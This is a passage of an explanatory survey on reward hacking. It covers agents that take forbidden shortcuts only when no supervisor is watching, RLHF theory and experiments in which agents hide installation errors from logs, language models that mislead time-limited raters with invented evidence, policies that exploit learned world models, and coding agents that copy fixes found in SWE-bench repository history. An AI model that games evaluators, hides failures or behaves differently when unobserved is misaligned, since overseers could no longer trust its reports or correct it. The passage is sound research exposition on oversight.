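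Osei proves that, in this environment,

gain in sensor score = dirt delivered + penalised events

A program that can count the penalised events can calculate the true reward by subtraction. The penalty works because the simulator supplies information that the sensor lacks, so a designer with only the cheap sensor could not use the penalty. The experiment used a single fixed layout, and the new agent learned partly from 20 recordings of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the result.

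### Better observations for the agent

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) investigated whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They created nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments, and in five cases the true reward fell. In one experiment, they varied the quality of the agent's observations.

The agent in that experiment managed a simulated COVID epidemic. Each day it received test results, but not the actual number of infections, and decided whether to tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions. The proxy reward included infections and the severity of the restrictions, and the true reward also included political cost. When Pan and colleagues improved the agent's observations by increasing the rate of random testing, the proxy reward stayed about the same, while the true reward fell slightly.

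Another of their results suggests a possible reason. Agents with larger networks introduced restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it was politically damaging. More testing might similarly have let the agent act sooner. Still, the testing result is weak evidence that better observations increase gaming, because the drop was small, it appeared in one environment, and the agent did not earn a noticeably higher proxy reward from the extra information.

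The effect of better observations should depend on what they contain. In another of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden square. It loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can observe when. It can therefore maximise its reward by taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent.

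Hiding the supervisor from the agent would remove this option. The shortcut would then carry an average penalty of 15 points, and each extra step carries a penalty of 1 point, so the agent should always take the longer route if it adds fewer than 15 steps. In practice, hiding the supervisor may be difficult, because other observations could reveal whether one is present.

More recently, Çağatan and Zhao used the same gridworld to train language models with reinforcement learning. In one test, they gave a model a history of ten past steps instead of two, hoping it would detect and correct its own exploitative behaviour. It learned to take the unsafe shortcut anyway. The longer history could help the model detect the behaviour, but the reward still favoured the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

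## Evaluators who see only part of what the agent does

When no program can measure success, a designer can ask people to judge the agent's behaviour. People notice many failures that a simple reward program would miss, but appearances can mislead them too, just as one program wrongly counted a hallucinated monster as the Oracle.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the usual reward (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). They used preference-based reward learning, in which a reward model is trained on a person's choices between two short video clips. As training went on, the person judged new pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. Making those choices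 took the person less than an hour, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience, so the person saw only a small fraction of what it did.

The same project produced the simulated hand, or claw, that hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to people watching from a single viewpoint. A flat picture gives little idea of depth, so hovering looked like a real grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This changed O_H, the evaluator's observation function, without changing the learning algorithm, so a hovering claw and a real grasp now produced different pictures. The lines help only with depth, so a claw that touched the object without gripping it might still have passed.

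### What the evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of this kind of failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF means training agents on people's judgements, and developers widely use it to train chatbots. A person who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read to write it, but earlier theory assumed that the evaluator sees everything that matters.

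In this model, the agent observes the full state, while the evaluator receives only an observation of each state. Let s be the sequence of states in a run, o the sequence of observations, and G(s) the run's true return. The evaluator's belief B(s | o) is the probability they assign to each possible run s after seeing o. These probabilities could come from Bayes' rule, but the theory requires only that they add up to 1.

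The evaluator scores a run by its average return under this belief. If a run s always produces the same observations, O(s), its apparent return is

G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and hovering is worth 0, both look the same on camera, and the evaluator is 90% sure that the claw is holding the object. Both runs then have an apparent return of 9. The evaluator overestimates the hovering claw by 9 and underestimates the real grasp by 1. Lang and colleagues define these errors as

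E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) for overestimation

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)) for underestimation

The evaluator chooses between two runs according to the usual preference formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones. Standard RLHF treats each choice as a comparison of what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, its reward model therefore learns the apparent return, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The agent then maximises J_obs, the average apparent return of its policy, instead of J, the average true return. Lang and colleagues argue that the same applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model.

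### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- In deceptive inflation, the average overestimation error is higher than under the reference policy, and so is the apparent return.
- In overjustification, the average underestimation error is lower than under the reference policy, but so is the true return.

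The hovering claw is a case of deceptive inflation. To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Spending the full hour on the details of the work would give the advisor a more accurate picture but leave no time to plan. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions, so a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without any plan to deceive.

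They then prove a result about cases where training produces a policy π_obs that has the highest apparent return but is not truly optimal. Relative to any truly optimal policy π* that does not have the highest apparent return, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the evaluator chooses according to the formula, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the best policy for the learned reward.

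The proof is short. For any single run, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over all the runs of a policy gives

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side must increase by the same amount, so the average overestimation error rises or the average underestimation error falls. Higher overestimation together with higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with lower J is overjustification.

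The theorem does not determine how large the loss will be, and it does not imply that the learned policy looks better than it is. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has four options, and the best looks the same to the evaluator as a terrible one. The agent therefore picks a different option, which is worth more than the evaluator thinks but less than the best. In another example, an agent that starts in a bad place through no choice of its own gives up some reward to hide where it started.

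### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can now stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. A successful installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A success then produces the same log as usual, but a failure leaves no trace in the log and subtracts r more points, because the user would rather know about it.

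If the agent hides a failure or decides to stop, the log is the same and mentions only the driver. An evaluator who reads this log assigns probability q to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − q to it having stopped. If r = 1 and q = 0.5, the log has an apparent return of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. A log with a visible error has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, so the evaluator prefers the log that mentions only the driver.

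The table gives the average returns when the installation succeeds half the time.

| Action after installing the driver | True return | Apparent return, q = 0.5 | Apparent return, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

With q at 0.5, the agent learns to hide errors, and the evaluator overestimates its work by 1.5 points on average. With q at 0.9, it learns to show them. The agent switches at q = 5/(5 + r), or about 0.83 here, so the evaluator has to be very suspicious of a log that shows no errors before the agent learns to show them.

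Suspicion causes a different problem when the installation is unlikely to work. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, trying it with errors shown has a true return of −2.5, and the agent should stop. But with q at 0.9, stopping has an apparent return of −4.4, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it is not hiding one, which is called overjustification. A more trusting evaluator would not help, because the agent would then go back to hiding errors. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no value of q makes stopping look best, because a hidden attempt looks the same as stopping if it fails and better if it succeeds.

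In a companion example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A success adds 5 points and a failure subtracts 1. The normal log reports only errors, so it looks the same whether the installation succeeded or the agent never tried it. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but this annoys the user, which subtracts 1 point. If the installation succeeds half the time, an attempt adds an average of 2 points with the normal log and 1.5 with the detailed log.

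If an evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, an agent appears to gain 4.5 points by doing nothing, so the agent learns to stop. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the apparent gain from the normal log falls to −0.25, and the agent learns to produce the unwanted detailed log.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator. They trained a reward model on the evaluator's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, then calculated the best policy for that reward model. They did this with standard RLHF and with a version that accounts for the evaluator's belief. Each result was the same in all ten training runs.

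| Task and evaluator | Standard RLHF | RLHF that knows the belief | Truly best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, q = 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, q = 0.9 | Show errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust in silence | Stop | Normal log | Normal log |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust in silence | Detailed log | Normal log | Normal log |

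Further experiments under standard RLHF varied the penalties and the evaluator's beliefs. In the CUDA task, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy task, it matched the theory except in four cases, where the agent produced a detailed log instead of stopping. Because the simulated evaluator follows the theory's formula, these tests confirm the calculations but do not show how often real people cause such failures.

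The third row also shows that the name "overjustification" can mislead. The agent that stops meets the definitions of both failures, although it justifies nothing. It lowers the underestimation error only because it never installs NumPy, so there is no success for the evaluator to underestimate.

### Recovering the true return

An evaluator with a limited view cannot always prevent these failures by choosing differently. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first leads to outcome A and the second to outcome B. The third is the best action, and usually leads to outcome C but occasionally to A. B and C look the same to the evaluator, so any reward model trained on the evaluator's choices must give them equal value. As a result, the agent never takes the third action, whatever the evaluator prefers. It takes the second, which never risks A, if B and C are valued above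 A, and the first if they are valued below it.

The alternative is to change how the learning algorithm interprets the choices. If it knows the evaluator's belief, it can look for a true return that would explain them. Lang and colleagues prove how far this can succeed. Suppose we add some function G′ to the true return. The evaluator's choices stay the same if G′ averages to zero under their belief for every observation they could receive:

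Σₛ B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every o

The ambiguity is the set of such functions that could also arise from rewards for individual states. In linear algebra notation, it is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ converts rewards for states into returns for runs. If the set contains only zero, the choices determine the true return up to a constant. If it contains other functions, even unlimited comparisons cannot rule them out.

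The CUDA task has this ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose the evaluator thinks both equally likely. Both are actually worth 10, but values of −10 with errors shown and 30 with errors hidden would lead to the same choices. With a 50% chance of success, those values give installing a return of 13 with errors hidden and −6.5 with errors shown. An algorithm that knows the evaluator's belief perfectly could therefore still learn to hide errors, as it did in the first row of the table. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result to luck. They also give an example in which some of the return functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

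The NumPy task has no ambiguity. The runs that the evaluator can identify with certainty determine every value except that of a quiet success. If the evaluator values a silent log at 0.5 points more than stopping, and the algorithm knows that the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning success, then a success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If the algorithm assumed 20%, it would value a quiet success at 2.5 points. Trying the installation with the normal log would then seem to add only 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 points, less than the 1.5 for the detailed log, and the agent would go back to writing detailed logs. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred return, but the constant of proportionality varies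 by task and can be large. In this case, the assumed probability must be below 12.5% for the agent to choose correctly.

Probably no one could specify a real evaluator's belief this precisely. Each CUDA run lasts only three steps, whereas a real software agent's log might contain thousands of lines. Beliefs also differ from person to person, and Lang and colleagues doubt that people form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. They also call their formula for human choices optimistic. Their calculations are more convincing as an explanation of how the failures arise than as a method for preventing them.

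In the model, the evaluator's belief also stays fixed while training changes the agent. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. For example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA with errors hidden would recognise every silent log as a failure, so hiding errors would no longer improve the agent's evaluation. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that evaluators should at least learn about the agent's new habits as they develop.

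An evaluator could check some runs in full, which takes more resources, and judge the rest from partial observations. Another option is to question the agent about the parts the evaluator did not see, although nobody yet has a reliable way to make sure the answers are true.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole runs with beliefs about features, such as whether the claw is holding the object. A run's true return is a weighted sum of its features, and the evaluator's score is the same sum with the features they believe are present:

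G(s) = Σ λ_f(s) R_f

score(o) = Σ ε_f(o) R_f

Both sums run over the features f, where λ_f(s) is how strongly feature f is actually present, ε_f(o) is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R_f is how much the evaluator likes it.

In the claw task, suppose an evaluator gives 10 points to a clip of the hovering claw because they believe it is holding the object. Standard RLHF would learn that hovering is worth 10. An algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs would credit the 10 points to holding the object, and hovering would have a return of 0 because the claw is not holding anything.

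This model also covers evaluators who see everything but cannot understand it. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who has the full text of an attempted mathematical proof but lacks the skill to tell whether it is correct.

Feedback determines the return only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose the evaluator cares about whether the claw is holding the object and whether the object is undamaged, but in every clip believes that both are true or that neither is. A score of 10 when they believe both could come from 10 for holding and 0 for no damage, or from 5 for each. A clip in which they believe the claw is holding a damaged object would settle this. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity about the return remains.

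Nobody has a list of all the features a person cares about, but they prove that a substitute can work. Its features must translate linearly into the person's own, in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs about each observation, and it must be complete. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model but leave experiments to future work. A larger set of features is more likely to include what the person cares about, but it leaves more weights to determine, so completeness is probably harder to achieve. A person's corrections can sometimes reveal a feature that the model lacks, but only if the person notices that something is wrong.

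The method also requires someone to know each run's actual features. In a simulator, a program could check whether the claw is holding the object, but a designer with such a program might use it to calculate the reward directly. The method would be most useful when a system can detect what happened but has no measure of how much people care about it.

### Raters who run out of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF can teach a language model to fool real people. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models in separate experiments. One learned from people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For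 the programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the programmers ten minutes for each program. The outputs' actual correctness was determined using independent answers and a full set of tests.

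| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of wrong judgements | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after RLHF, but the share that were correct barely rose. In the first row, people's judgments after RLHF were less accurate than chance. If we treat approval as apparent return and correctness as true return, this is deceptive inflation relative to the model before RLHF.

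The raters could read the whole passage, run the program and write their own tests, but they had too little time to check everything. A few simple tests work much like the single camera, because very different programs can produce the same results on them. Wrong programs usually failed the first test that a rater wrote before RLHF, but some passed all of the rater's tests afterwards. In one such case, the program from after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

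The trained model also wrote more complicated code with fewer helper functions. This made errors harder to find by reading, so raters relied more on their tests, which the model had become good at passing. When answering questions, it made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with invented or selectively quoted evidence.

Raters put in no less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. The programming result is the least certain. It has a p-value of 0.049 and comes from only ten raters, and the experiment used a reward that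 the researchers had designed to imitate human checking. The language models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters each, and the study did not test more skilled raters or raters with more time.

Looking inside the model did not solve the problem. Other researchers had used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it in response to a trigger. The probe worked almost perfectly on that model, but an improved version did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF, possibly because the first model had learned a distinct internal signal for sabotage, whereas RLHF had only made the other models' ordinary mistakes more convincing.

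### Reports and hidden intentions

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment. This leaves out agents that describe their own work, such as one that manages a person's savings and claims they are growing when they are shrinking. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses a broader observation function, which takes the whole run as input, including the agent's actions, and returns the part that the evaluator judges. An agent's written report is one of its actions, so it can be part of what the evaluator sees. If the evaluator believed such reports, a robot could claim that an object was in its claw without having to make it look that way.

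A system that learns from people also has a limited view of them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a chatbot receives a user's words and clicks but cannot observe the user's goals, beliefs or feelings. For example, a user might write "OK, thanks" because the answer solved the problem or because they have given up. A reward model that rates only the latest message gives both cases the same score. The paper proposes modelling the conversation as a POMDP in which the user's state of mind is hidden. Earlier messages could then help distinguish the two cases, since a user who has asked the same question three times has probably given up. The history contains no such clue if the user gave up after one message.

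## Training inside a learned model of Doom

An agent that trains in an inaccurate simulator can learn the wrong behaviour even if its reward is correct and its evaluator sees everything. The risk is greater when the simulator is a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict what the environment will do next. Agents train in such models because this is often faster, cheaper or safer than training in the real environment.

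In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a learned model of a scenario in the video game Doom. Monsters across the room throw fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive runs exceeds 750.

Their system has three parts:

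1. A vision network compresses each frame into 64 numbers.
2. A prediction network takes those numbers and the player's action, and predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. It also carries a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, which summarises what has happened so far.
3. A controller chooses the movement from a weighted sum of its inputs. It has only 1,088 weights, one for each of the 64 numbers and one for each number in the hidden state.

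Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a player moving at random and trained the first two networks on them. The prediction network then replaced the game throughout the controller's training. Each prediction became the controller's next input, and a predicted death ended the run. An evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of controller weights, favouring those that kept the player alive longest.

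### Fireballs that never appeared

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball disappear, but neither trick works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the learned model. First, the model only approximates the game and did not reproduce the number of monsters correctly, so some movements lead to situations unlike the model's training data, where its predictions are wrong. Second, the controller received the prediction network's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of only the screen.

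The first is an error in the transition function, the rule for how states change, and the second is an error in the agent's observation function. Inside the model, the hidden state, the current 64 numbers and the action determine the probabilities of everything that can happen next. The controller receives the hidden state and the 64 numbers, so it observes the full state of the simulated game. In the real game, the prediction network still runs, updating the hidden state from real frames and passing it to the controller. But there the hidden state is only a summary of the past, and the monsters' behavior does not depend on it.

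Exploits come from errors in the model's predictions, though access to the hidden state could make them easier to find. A controller that sees only the frames could still come across the same exploit. If the predictions were perfect, a controller that used the hidden state would do as well in the game as in the model.

A researcher could test how much access to the hidden state matters by training controllers in the same model with and without it, then comparing how far their scores fall when they move to the real game. The controllers without it would need their own memory, or they would also lose useful information about the past. Ha and Schmidhuber removed the hidden state in a car-racing game, and the average score fell from 906 to 632. Those controllers trained in the real game, so the result shows that the hidden state is useful but doesn't show whether it helps a controller exploit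 a model.

### Making the predictions more random

To remedy this, they added randomness. The prediction network gives a probability distribution over what happens next, and the simulator draws one outcome from it. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. At τ = 1, the simulator uses the learned probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely outcomes, and a higher one makes unlikely outcomes more common.

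Under the usual formula, an outcome with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ). Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. That chance rises to about 16% at τ = 1.3, but falls to 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it over 100 runs of the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
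|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored nearly perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random movement in the actual game. The monsters in the model never fired at this setting, whatever the controller did, so it didn't need a trick to survive. A controller without access to the hidden state would also have had nothing to dodge, so the model's inaccuracy was enough to cause this failure.

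More randomness made exploits harder to find, but too much made the task harder to learn, because fireballs moved erratically and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness, from 1.15 to 1.30 cut the score in the real game by about a third, to just above the pass mark, although the results varied less. Designers also have to test in the real game to choose the temperature, since the setting with the highest score in the model, 0.10, had the lowest real score in the table.

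### Planning over shorter horizons

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts Skalse and colleagues' test for hackable rewards. A world model is exploitable if some policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. If every randomised policy is allowed, every model is exploitable unless all policies rank in the same order in the model as in reality, or all policies have the same value in either the model or reality. Allowing only policies close to the best does not prevent exploitability.

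As with hackable rewards, the test does not measure the damage, so the paper also derives a limit on it. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the most probability it misplaces after any action in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper's result can be rearranged to give

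ε = h(h − 1) / (h − 1 + 1/δ)

If one policy's return is higher than another's by more than ε in the model, its return in reality cannot be lower than the other's by more than ε. When δ is 0.001, ε is about 0.09 for a horizon of 10 steps and about 9 for a horizon of 100 steps, which are 1% and 9% of the highest possible return for those horizons.

δ is the model's largest error anywhere, so one large error is enough to make the guarantee weak. If a real monster fires 10% of the time in some state and the model's monster never does, δ is at least 0.1. At a horizon of 100, ε is then at least 91 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee rules out very little. The theory also assumes that the agent observes the full state.

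The agent in *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses its model to plan only a short way ahead, and plans again after every real step. Over 30 test episodes of swinging up a two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed little. The paper suggests that the short horizon and frequent replanning are probably responsible, but a single task cannot show how well this works elsewhere.

### Penalties for disagreement

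If no more real data is available, a designer can discourage the agent from entering situations that the recordings do not cover. One way to detect these is to train several models on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where there is plenty of data and diverge where there is little. The agent then trains on

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

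where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three models of Doom estimate the player's chance of surviving the next few seconds. Their estimates are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82 for an ordinary dodge, and 0.60, 0.95 and 1.00 for a movement that seems to make a fireball vanish. The second movement has the higher average, 0.85 compared with 0.80. If the agent's score is the average minus a penalty equal to the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, the dodge scores 0.76 and the second movement 0.45, so the agent learns to dodge.

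*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a stricter method, MOReL (2020), which sends the agent into a state it cannot leave whenever the model is too uncertain. MOReL has strong guarantees about how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

These penalties also discourage the agent from using good strategies that are missing from the recordings. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, argue that this gives up some of the benefit of having a model. The penalties also miss any error that all the models share. For example, they would probably not have helped with Doom at the lowest temperature, because models trained on the same recordings would all tend to treat the monsters not firing as the most likely outcome.

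### Fresh data from the agent's own runs

Programmers can fix a hand-written simulator by editing its code. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the game StarCraft II that learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, so that the game's built-in player took over and fought for them. The researchers stopped this by changing what happened at the boundary. A learned model has no such rule to edit, so the usual fix is to train it more on better data.

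Ha and Schmidhuber had already suggested training the agent in the model, having it play the real game, adding the new recordings to the model's training data, and then repeating the cycle. They also proposed rewarding the agent in the real game for reaching situations that the model predicts badly. This is the opposite of a disagreement penalty, and it makes sense only if the agent can collect the missing data.

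*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) tested this loop on a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and base. The policy controlled one team and trained only in the learned model, in episodes of 1,400 steps. It received the same observation the real game provides and had no access to the model's hidden state, but it still exploited the model's errors.

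In two runs with fresh data but no further safeguard, the policy repeatedly improved to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then collapsed to between 0 and 8 within a few updates. The policy was learning to stop fighting, because training penalised deaths and the model gave too much credit for gaining experience safely. Over one collapse, no measurement taken inside the model had a correlation stronger than 0.37 with real wins, while kills and deaths in the real game had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82.

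Kieto also measured how accurately the models predicted real games that the final policy played and the models had not trained on. The table shows the errors after 200 steps and how many towers the models predicted would fall for each tower that fell.

| Prediction from | Hero position error | Hero health error | Tower health error | Predicted falls per real fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fresh data | 22.8 | 127.5 | 87.0 | 1.79 |
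| Model with continual fresh data | 9.7 | 69.4 | 42.7 | 1.16 |
| Assuming nothing changes | 28.5 | 104.9 | 48.8 | – |

The first model had predicted about the right number of tower falls on its original kind of data. A designer who tested it only on similar recordings would have missed the problem, as happened with the driving agents that learned from a brake light.

To measure how much the better model helped, Kieto froze both models and trained the same starting policy in each, using two random seeds. Policies trained in the old model won 49.0% of real games and those trained in the new one won 58.2%, a difference of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7).

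The collapses continued with fresh data alone and stopped only when training also penalized the policy for moving too far from the version with the best record in real games so far. With this penalty and the one for deaths removed, the policy won 70.2% of 600 real games, compared with 33.7% before the loop began.

All of these wins came from one side of an uneven game. The policy won no games from the other side, and neither did the opponent when it played against itself. The loop also used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy, so these results are not evidence that a learned model reduces the need for real experience. Each of the main training runs used a single seed.

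The model's remaining errors may have shaped how the policy played. The improved model produced only 17% as many stuns as the real game, and the policy rarely used them. A stun came before 7% of the policy's kills, compared with 26% of the opponent's. Kieto suggests that the policy could learn only what the model represented well, but notes that nobody has tested this by correcting the stuns and retraining.

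### Repairing a model without new recordings

When real runs are too dangerous or expensive to collect, Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing people two imagined runs and asking which is more realistic. Asking which run does the task better could make matters worse. In a maze, people might choose a run that passes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner.

The method uses the standard preference formula but replaces a run's total reward with the logarithm of its probability under the model, so training makes realistic runs more likely. RENEW also starts more of the imagined runs where an ensemble of models disagrees, so fewer comparisons cover what the model already predicts well.

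In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of movements the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. Choosing the starting points evenly gave 93.2%. A program that knew the true outcomes made the comparisons, so the tests do not show how well people would do. The tests measured prediction errors and disagreement, not whether agents trained in the repaired model performed better. Comparisons also carry little information, and training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match or beat training on 1,000 recorded transitions.

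### Dreamer 4

The largest of these learned simulators use far more data than the Doom model did. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter world model on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first learned to imitate the players and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model, without practising in the real game. Murphy attributes the agent's success without new data from the game to the more powerful model and the large, varied set of recordings.

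In 1,000 hour-long tests in the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of the tests, and no agent trained only on recordings had obtained one before. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes on average to get one. Dreamer 4 did better than agents trained by imitation alone, so at least some of what it learned in the model carried over to the game. Ha and Schmidhuber measured how much better their agent did in the model than in Doom itself, but these success rates do not measure that gap for Dreamer 4.

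Several design choices probably limited exploitation. The imagined runs started from recorded situations, and a penalty kept the policy close to the one learned by imitation. Half of the training data came from recordings in which a player completed one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues left that half out when training the model to predict what happens next, so that it would not predict success too often.

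Dreamer 4's policy, like the Doom controller, takes the internal activity of its world model as input. A policy with this access can therefore still work in the real game, and Kieto's results show that withholding access does not prevent exploitation. Neither experiment compared the same agent with and without access, so it is still unknown how much access contributed to the Doom exploit.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. This is a useful check on ordinary play, but the person was not searching for movements that break the simulator. The model still had errors that an agent might exploit. Items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

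## Coding agents whose workspace contains the answer

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, run programs and often reach the internet. Its observation space includes every file, record of past changes and web page those tools can reach, and if the answer is in any of them, the agent can score well without doing the task. This can happen even though coding agents usually work on real software rather than in a learned model of it, and so have no faulty predictions to exploit.

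Designers can include an answer in a coding agent's workspace without noticing, because nobody can check everything the agent can observe. A software project may have thousands of stored versions, and an internet connection adds most of what anyone has published. A walking robot, by comparison, may have only a few dozen inputs, which its designer can check one by one.

### A fix left in the project's history

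SWE-bench is a widely used family of benchmarks for coding agents. According to Epoch AI, the version called SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs that developers had already fixed in twelve popular Python projects. The agent receives the code from before the fix and the original description of the bug. After the agent changes the code, a grading program runs the tests that came with the developers' fix.

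A software project's history stores a snapshot of the code, called a commit, each time someone changes it. Later commits remain in the history even when the visible files are returned to an old one. In 2025, a report on the benchmark's GitHub page pointed out that the workspaces still contained later commits, including the fixes. Some agents had searched the history, found the fix and applied it. One agent noted that later versions of the project had already corrected the bug and concluded that it should make the same change.

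The maintainers replied that this was a bug in the benchmark. They had tried to remove the later history, but some of it remained, and they have since patched the workspaces. They also said the bug had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models. But the people who reported it had searched only briefly and had no automatic way to check older runs, so the true share is unknown.

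The grading program receives only the finished code, so it could not have detected that the agent copied the fix. A copied fix earns the same score as one the agent worked out itself.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) is a harder successor designed to resist contamination, which usually means that the answers were in a model's training data. Leading models solved 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But its workspaces had the same leak through project history, which keeping answers out of the training data does not prevent.

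### New routes to the answer during training

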